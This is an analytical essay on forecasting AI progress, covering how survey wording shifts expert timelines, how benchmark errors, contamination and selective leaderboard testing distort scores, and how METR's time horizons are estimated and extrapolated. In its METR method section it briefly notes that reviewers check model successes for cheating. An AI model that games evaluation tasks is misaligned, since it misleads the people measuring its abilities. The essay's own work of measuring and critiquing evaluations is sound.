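Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Respondents had to choose from three, with no "none of these" option, and even the slow one included a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can make a three-minute song that listeners judge to be as good as a major label's. Robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand, and worried that labelling them "slow" would pull everyone's answers upwards, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

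One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario. He added that others had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

Parts of the scenario support each side. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, although their question has stricter terms. The scenario requires much less of AI in science, where it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems and people still make almost all the breakthroughs. Respondents who pick one scenario as a whole must decide how far a discovery by AI would make up for the lack of a household robot. Two people who expect the same future could decide differently.

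Nobody knows how much the labels affected the 23%, because everyone saw the same version. To measure the effect, the institute would have to show a different set of scenarios to a random half of the panel. It has said it is testing framing effects within LEAP.

Bouchard pointed to an earlier survey by the institute as a warning. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. The report's author thought this problem was specific to measuring very low probabilities. That seems fair, since someone who types "5" into a percentage box may only mean "small". An answer of 23% could hardly change by that much, but a shift of ten points would be enough to change how people read it.

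### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has compared different wordings in its surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016. It describes human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The question about full automation follows a series of questions about particular occupations.

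Scott Alexander gives the 2016 medians in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The later medians come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, because occupations consist of tasks. Full automation should therefore become possible at the same time as HLMI or earlier, but researchers put it 69 years later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that nobody can take both answers literally. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard thought that people could reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations amount to the same thing. A job may involve responsibility, or skill in combining tasks,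 that a list of tasks leaves out, but it is hard to see how that would explain such a long gap.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives another explanation, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This would explain the gap, but it doesn't match the question. AI Impacts asked when machines *could be built* to do each occupation, so an occupation may be fully automatable while everyone in it still has a job. Some respondents may have made the same mistake and thought about when people would lose their jobs.

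Even the direction of change depended on the wording. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. A journalist could have used the same surveys to report either that experts had barely changed their minds or that they had become far more sceptical. From 2022 to 2023, both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and full automation by 48. This comparison is much safer because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly identical questions to the earlier surveys. It is still imperfect because AI Impacts recruited researchers from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023.

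### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Some respondents name the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others give the probability that it will happen by fixed dates, such as ten or twenty years ahead. Both groups are describing points on the same probability curve, so their answers should have agreed in 2016, but they did not. Alexander cites a question about sorting images, where researchers asked to name a year gave 2020 for a 50% chance, while those asked for the chance by 2026 also said 50%.

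Neither group gives a whole curve, so the analyst has to construct one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how the analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves into one. Both steps involve choices made by the analyst rather than the respondents.

The first step can matter a lot. A hypothetical respondent gives full automation a 10% chance within 20 years and a 20% chance within 40. If that chance keeps rising by half a percentage point a year, it reaches 50% after 100 years. If instead the yearly chance of automation, given that it hasn't happened yet, stays constant, the total reaches 50% after about 124 years. Both curves fit her answers, which don't cover anything beyond 40 years.

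Something similar happened with the 2016 results. A table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that the median researcher gave full automation a 50% chance within 100 years. The better-known figure of 122 years comes from the combined curves.

Adamczewski recommends against reporting only a median. He pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and both forms of answer, to get a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range describes what the researchers told AI Impacts better than either 2047 or 2116 does. However, pooling treats the disagreement between wordings as ordinary uncertainty, so the forecast is for an event that has no precise definition.

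Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, keeps all the wordings and reports how sensitive the answers are to them. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that using a single wording would give tidier results, but readers couldn't tell that another wording might have moved the date by decades.

Alexander thinks a few words changed the experts' answers so much because most of them had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares the surveys to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". People with firm views would give the same answer either way, but the choice of word can sway someone who has never thought about the question. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms, which does little to prepare anyone for a question about the end of human labour. Alexander suspects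 that they picked a number of years that sounded sober but was still soon enough to be interesting. When AI Impacts repeated its questions about 32 narrower milestones in 2022, six years after the first survey, the typical predicted date was three years later. Giving the same number of years again would have made it six years later, so the researchers were partly doing that and partly forecasting a date.

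### The newest edition

AI Impacts ran its latest survey of researchers in 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. "Sooner" is meaningful only when comparing answers to the same wording, because switching from the question about full automation to the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have brought the date decades closer in any year of the survey.

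The delay also matters, because these opinions were about two years old when they came out, which is a long time in this field. In early 2026 the review of AGI forecasting still had to treat the 2023 edition as the most recent large survey, so the 2047 date given there reflected what researchers thought in October 2023. A larger sample does not fix this. AI Impacts calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own list shows 2,778 respondents for 2023.

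### Which AGI, and who decides

Newer surveys tend to use the term AGI, but their definitions differ in scope, standard and cost. LEAP asked its panel about its own definition in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. The table compares that definition with the ones above.

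| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Cost limit | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2047, asked in 2023 |
| Full automation (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2116, asked in 2023 |
| AGI (2026 review) | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | None in the definition | None of its own |
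| AGI (LEAP Wave 8) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | Five times human labour | 2050, asked in 2026 |

A commercial system that did all office work superbly, but at three times the cost of human staff, could count as AGI under LEAP's definition. It would not count as HLMI, because it costs too much and cannot do physical work such as bricklaying. A system that did most jobs well but failed at one mainly non-physical occupation might meet the review's definition but not LEAP's, which requires success in all such occupations. Metaculus uses another definition for "weakly general AI", which includes playing an Atari game.

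LEAP's date also has two conditions attached. Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a year on the assumption that this does happen, and 2050 is the median of those answers, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get an ordinary probability, a reader has to multiply by the 80%:

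- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

So these experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some year after 2050, roughly 2057 if the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

The vote adds uncertainty. A majority might recognise AGI years after it arrives, or announce it too early out of excitement. The institute has planned waves of the survey through 2028, and nobody knows who would be on the panel in 2050. The AGI question does avoid the confusion over the rapid scenario, because "more than half will agree" either happens or doesn't, so it can have a probability.

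The Forecasting Research Institute's article defines AGI in two different ways. The body gives the detailed version in the table, while a footnote dates AGI to the year when a commercial system first beats the best people at nearly all non-physical work. The footnote also leaves out the cost limit and the vote. A system that beats 95% of professionals in every office job would meet only the definition in the body, while one that beats the world's best at nearly all tasks but is hopeless at a single occupation would meet only the one in the footnote. The detailed version fits the reported results better, since it comes with the panel majority and the condition about 2100, but someone who quotes the footnote will attach the date 2050 to a different system.

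The superforecasters' median in the same wave was 2047, the same year that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave for HLMI. The match is a coincidence. The superforecasters were estimating when a panel would give its verdict on office work, assuming it ever does, while the researchers were estimating when machines would be able to do everything, assuming that science continues undisrupted.

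Comparing the experts' dates is even riskier. The move from 2047 in 2023 to 2050 in 2026 looks like experts losing confidence in fast progress, but answers to a question that LEAP also asked twice shifted slightly in the opposite direction. The question was how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

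## Why headline benchmarks mislead forecasters

Equal gains in a benchmark score can represent very different amounts of progress. The test can also change or stop being useful between the forecast and the question's resolution. Scores have these problems even though anyone can look them up, which seems to avoid arguments about wording.

### What a percentage measures

A model that scores 40% on a benchmark earned credit for 40% of its items, so the score depends on how many easy and hard items the benchmark happens to include. If half the items are about equally hard, a modest improvement that takes models past that level can add nearly fifty percentage points, while a larger improvement at other difficulty levels barely changes the score.

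Even when difficulty is well spread, points near the ends of the scale are usually harder to gain than points in the middle. A common remedy is to convert the share of correct answers, p, into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

When a model's score improves from 2% to 4%, its odds rise from 2/98 to 4/96 and its log-odds from −3.89 to −3.18, a gain of 0.71. A rise from 10% to 20% takes the log-odds from −2.20 to −1.39, a gain of 0.81. In log-odds, the two-point gain is almost as large as the ten-point one. Each row of this table shows the same gain of 0.71.

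| From | To | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 |

The conversion comes from item-response theory, the statistical theory behind many school exams. In its simplest model, the log-odds of solving an item equal the solver's ability minus the item's difficulty. If all items were equally hard, the log-odds of the total score would track ability exactly. Items on real tests vary in difficulty, so the relationship is only approximate.

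Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which every unit represents the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and he argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Log-odds don't provide one, because they correct for the compression of scores near 0% and 100% on a particular test but don't measure how much a gain on that test matters.

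Faulty items distort the top of the scale further. Suppose that 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, so that a correct solution to those problems earns nothing. If a model improves from solving 90% of the problems to 99%, its score rises only from 81% to 89%. In log-odds, the apparent gain is 0.65, while the real gain is 2.40. A forecaster who doesn't know about the bad keys would conclude that progress had slowed.

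### Two tests that wore out

The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Epoch AI changed the test before GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, a score reported in QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

In May 2026 Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the final count in June, given in the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across all tiers, or 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

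If all 19 of those errors denied credit for correct answers, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4. Some of the errors may have been less serious, so the ceiling was probably higher. Still, whether a model would pass 80% also depended on whether Epoch AI would fix the test, and people forecasting that result in 2025 probably didn't know this.

But the repairs explain very little of the rise. Even with a ceiling of 62%, a score of 5% would correspond to only about 8% on a test without errors.

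Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and Astra solved 40 of them (97.6%). Going from 20 solved problems to 21 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 39 to 40 adds 0.72, about as much as going from a score of 2% to 4%. One lucky guess or one fixed error can therefore look like a big advance. Every problem in the tier has now been solved by at least one model, and Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

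OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 software problems from the AI Digest survey, in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gave two reasons for dropping it. First, some tests were too narrow and rejected good repairs that differed in some detail, while others were too wide and checked for things the task description never mentioned. Second, models had seen the benchmark's problems or solutions in training, which is called *contamination*. This could happen because the problems come from public software projects, whose repairs are on the internet.

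Bad tests lower scores and contamination raises them. There's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel, and their balance can change with every new model.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, it published an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A question writer who followed OpenAI's advice would have chosen another flawed benchmark.

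Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail: audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on whatever cleaner subset exists. The second score would be especially useful to forecasters, because a wide gap between the two scores would suggest that the headline score might change substantially if the benchmark were revised.

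A laboratory can also raise a score without any leak, by training its models on similar tasks. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The resulting skill is real, but a forecaster who treats these scores as a sample of everything AI can do will probably expect too much in other fields.

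### The same model with different tools

A benchmark score depends on the model's tools, instructions and computing budget as well as on the model itself. Epoch AI's standard FrontierMath test lets a model write and run Python code and cuts it off after a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI has used its own set-up. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists reasons why the two organisations' results for the same model may differ: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, allowed more computation, or tested on a version with 180 problems rather than Epoch AI's 290.

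The number of attempts, which kept o3's SWE-bench score from counting in the AI Digest survey, also affects FrontierMath results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs. The two sets of six differed, so it solved eight problems (17%) across both runs.

When companies launch a model, they usually choose which results to announce and how much to disclose about them. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, writes that the published scores seemed to put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at coding, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. He doubts that ranking because the companies disclosed so little about their prompts, tools and sampling that the scores may not be comparable.

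### Markets that settle on a popularity contest

Some prediction markets avoid companies' own numbers by using a public leaderboard. Polymarket, for instance, has run markets on which company will have the "best AI model" at the end of a month, and settled them by the top score on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Visitors to that site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site then turns the votes into ratings, in which a lead of d points corresponds to this chance of winning a vote:

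chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. That is enough to settle a market worth a lot of money, but few users would notice the difference.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and the random error in each early rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Later votes would reduce this error, though perhaps not before a prediction market resolves.

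The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. In an experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on similar requests by up to 112% in relative terms. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Even if they are right, "best AI model" in these markets means the model whose answers visitors to one website preferred on one day, so forecasts have to account for release dates and chatty prose as well as ability.

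### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a more meaningful unit than a percentage. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The chart of these horizons is now popular with AI forecasters. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling the underlying test the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

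METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of two and eight hours give four hours. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate.
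3. The model attempts each task several times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in step 4 uses log-odds again:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 8 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 78% chance of completing a one-hour task, and its 80% time horizon is only 48 minutes. For the same model, someone who wants an impressive number could therefore quote a time horizon ten times as long as someone who wants reliable work.

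An 8-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 8 hours. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do, so the model isn't working alone for 8 hours. The human in the comparison is more like a new freelancer than an employee who knows the project. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on one version of the test. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

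In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data to test whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. METR assumes that it does, using a straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas they estimated the relation from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. The difference matters most for models from around the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

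### A new ruler and an old one

In January 2026 METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR also switched to different testing software.

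| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR's estimates changed with its tasks, even though the models stayed the same. On the old tasks, the first model with a measured time horizon above three hours was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On the new tasks, GPT-5 had already passed that mark in August. A forecaster who predicted that a model would first pass it in September 2025 could have been too early or too late, depending on which tasks were used. METR had published uncertainty ranges with the old estimates, and most of the new estimates fell within them.

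### When few tasks are hard enough

METR calculates those ranges by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, fitting the curve again each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. If a model fails many long tasks, every sample contains plenty of failures, so the curves drop to 50% success at similar task lengths. That length is less certain for a model that solves most long tasks, because it depends on which of the few failures each sample happens to include.

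Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to this point. The first estimate for it was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, explaining the measure's limitations for METR (2026), wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with an estimate of about 12 hours and a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the range is wide because the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the range is far beyond anything METR tested.

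The choice of curve also begins to matter here. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now passed more tasks. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve steeper, so the curve fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Barry also tried leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the suite. Most models' results changed by no more than a tenth, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the few machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench, which Opus 4.6 handled far better than its predecessor. The scores seem legitimate rather than a result of contamination, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects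 that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect a result.

The human times are uncertain too. Barry thinks the longest tasks are probably a little shorter than METR's figures suggest, so the best models' time horizons could be about 30% too high, though he can't rule out an error anywhere from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounts for people who tried a task and failed, which makes tasks look longer and raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate barely changes in this reanalysis, so a forecast of the trend is more reliable than a forecast that some model will pass a given number of hours.

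In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported results on new, harder tasks on November 20. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

The report's full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is that much valuable research can't be marked automatically. METR therefore also gave models work that calls for judgment, and a forecaster who saw only the 27-hour figure would miss the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than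 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Two verdicts on AI forecasters

Even a capability as measurable as forecasting can look different on two measures. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

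In a Metaculus contest that ran from January to April, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Cassi's entry finished sixth among the bots.

The professionals' lead over the bot team averaged 1.25 points per question. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates these points as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to what happened. A lead of 1.25 points is equivalent to giving the correct answer a 60.8% probability when the other side gives it 60%. A year earlier, the lead was about 20 points, equivalent to 60% against 49%. With only 99 questions, the new lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.247).

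So the two results are compatible with each other, and the headlines make them sound further apart than they are. Metaculus could not show that people were better, and the institute could not show that AI was. They also measured different things:

| | ForecastBench | Metaculus contest |
|---|---|---|
| Human opponents | Superforecasters, last asked in 2024 | Ten professionals, on the same questions as the bots |
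| Comparison | Statistical adjustment between different questions | Direct |
| Questions | Data series, plus questions from markets and forecasting sites | Mostly events and published figures from early 2026 |
| AI side | Individual systems | Median or average of ten bots |

Metaculus's contest is the better evidence of how people and AI perform on the same questions because it compared them directly. But it ended in April and used few questions, and the professionals could read each other's forecasts and comments. ForecastBench includes newer AI systems, but its human baseline is ageing. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

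Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written before the July result, argues that the benchmark favours AI. It cites the old baseline, the many questions that reward access to data, and the frequent testing of many systems, one of which might eventually win by chance. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it benefits commercially if they stay ahead of AI. But its complaint about the baseline is sound, since the institute itself lists that problem. Its claim that superforecasters were far ahead on market questions was out of date within months.

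### From scores to useful work

GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's top tier, but it succeeded at only about 21% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced that benchmark, which uses real paid freelance jobs and measures how often people judge an AI's result to be at least as good as a human professional's. When the benchmark was introduced in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

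Progress on this kind of work has clearly been fast, but how it looks again depends on the scale. The rises from 2.5% to 21% and from 21% to 41.3% are each about 20 points, but in log-odds the first is 2.3 and the second is 1.0. The benchmark also gives no credit for a nearly finished project, which might still save a freelancer several hours.

Coding has a similar gap. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. At that rate, a score of 80% would mean about 40% of the repairs were good enough to use unchanged. METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit, because better prompting or human feedback might have improved the rejected repairs.

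Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger discrepancy between 80% time horizons estimated from general benchmark scores and those that OpenAI and Google derived from work inside their own companies. The benchmark-based figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against using time horizons from tidy test tasks to predict what AI will do in an office, but weaker evidence against METR's measurements. The benchmark-based figures are extrapolations, and METR has long said that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work and that most jobs are messier than its tasks.

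Defenders of benchmarks reply that they still rank models roughly correctly. When Epoch AI fixed errors in FrontierMath, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar (backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which is why Epoch AI can combine many of them into one Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of that agreement is weak evidence, because nearly everything about AI has improved with time, much as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. Agreement between benchmarks on models released within a few months of each other is better evidence.

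Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months apart, are one such pair. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* puts Fable at 174 on the index and Astra at 169. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable completed twice as many freelance projects as Astra. A forecaster could have guessed from the first two scores that Fable would complete more projects, but not how many more.

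## Extending a trend: which line, from where, for how long

The easiest forecast is that a trend will continue, and it can be hard to beat. Simple trend rules did better than the forecasters in the XPT. But two people who both extend "the trend" in AI may disagree widely because they measure its slope over different years or start from different points.

### Seven hours or forty-seven

Time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, have grown roughly exponentially. Extending that growth takes one formula:

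H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months that pass, and T is the doubling time in months. In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about one hour. The forecast for 20 months later, November 2026, depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |
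| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

Even the small difference between doubling times of 4 and 3.6 months adds 15 hours. The gaps widen with time. Three years from the start, a 7-month doubling time gives 35 hours and a 4-month doubling time gives 512.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. Growth from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months. Their own estimate is 3.6 months. A line through two points need not match a line fitted to many models, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

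The starting value is uncertain too. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the one-hour model, ranges from 32 to 106 minutes. With 27 hours as the end point, the doubling time is 3.5 months from the low end of that range and 5.1 months from the high end.

Joining results from different task sets can make a fast trend look slow. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months implies a doubling time of almost eight months, which looks like a sudden slowdown. But the new tasks and the very wide range around the February estimate could explain this figure even if progress had not slowed.

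### Where the line begins

The choice of years matters at least as much. In January 2026, METR fitted trends to three periods, using both its original tasks and its revised ones. The last two columns show what a one-hour time horizon would become after 20 months at each rate.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Forecast, original | Forecast, revised |
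|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 13 hours | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 48 hours | 117 hours |

Someone could therefore have cited METR's data to support a forecast of either 9 hours or 117 hours. The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old results for the three oldest models instead of retesting them.

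Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the unit of measurement. The trend line since 2023 starts with GPT-4, at less than 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which models could pass through quickly without improving much. This can't explain fast growth from one hour upwards.

An error that stretches every task's length by the same factor does less damage, because it moves the line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler considers a systematic error in the human times that would shift all time horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a 4-month doubling time, that would move a forecast date by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a 10% change would still shorten a 4-month doubling time to 3.6 months. Giving harder tasks to stronger people could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler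 couldn't test whether METR had done this.

### A new regime or a lucky streak

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth since 2024 looked about twice as fast, so forecasters in 2025 had to judge whether the faster rate would last.

Forecasters had good reasons to expect the faster trend to fade. It was based on a handful of models, and an unusually good year is often partly luck. Computer chips have also had spells of faster and slower improvement around a steadier long-run trend. METR itself suggested that companies might be collecting easy, one-time gains from training models as agents that carry out long tasks in many steps.

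The counterargument was that the cause of the speed-up could persist. Companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds, and they had much more computing power to put into it.

The evidence in mid-2025 was ambiguous. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought time horizons might reach 8 hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5, which came out that month, was a little over 2 hours. He put the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had made no very large jumps. Five months later METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so part of the apparent shortfall came from the old tasks.

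Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, often set his forecasts halfway between the slower and faster trends. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that progress stayed on the faster trend. He also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

Forecasting the midpoint between two trends limits the worst possible miss, but it can produce a number that fits neither trend. For November 2026, the trends give 7 and 32 hours, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 15 hours. Someone who thinks the two trends equally likely should expect a result near 7 or 32 hours, so a probability distribution with two peaks describes that belief better than a single figure.

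### Out of date within weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made her forecasts for 2026 on January 14, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. She estimated that if the trend since 2019 continued, the longest time horizon would be a little less than 20 hours at the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

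That adjustment was small. Going from 5 hours to 24 in the 13 months after Opus 4.5's release requires doubling every 5.7 months. Doubling every 4 months would give 48 hours, which was already above her 80th percentile.

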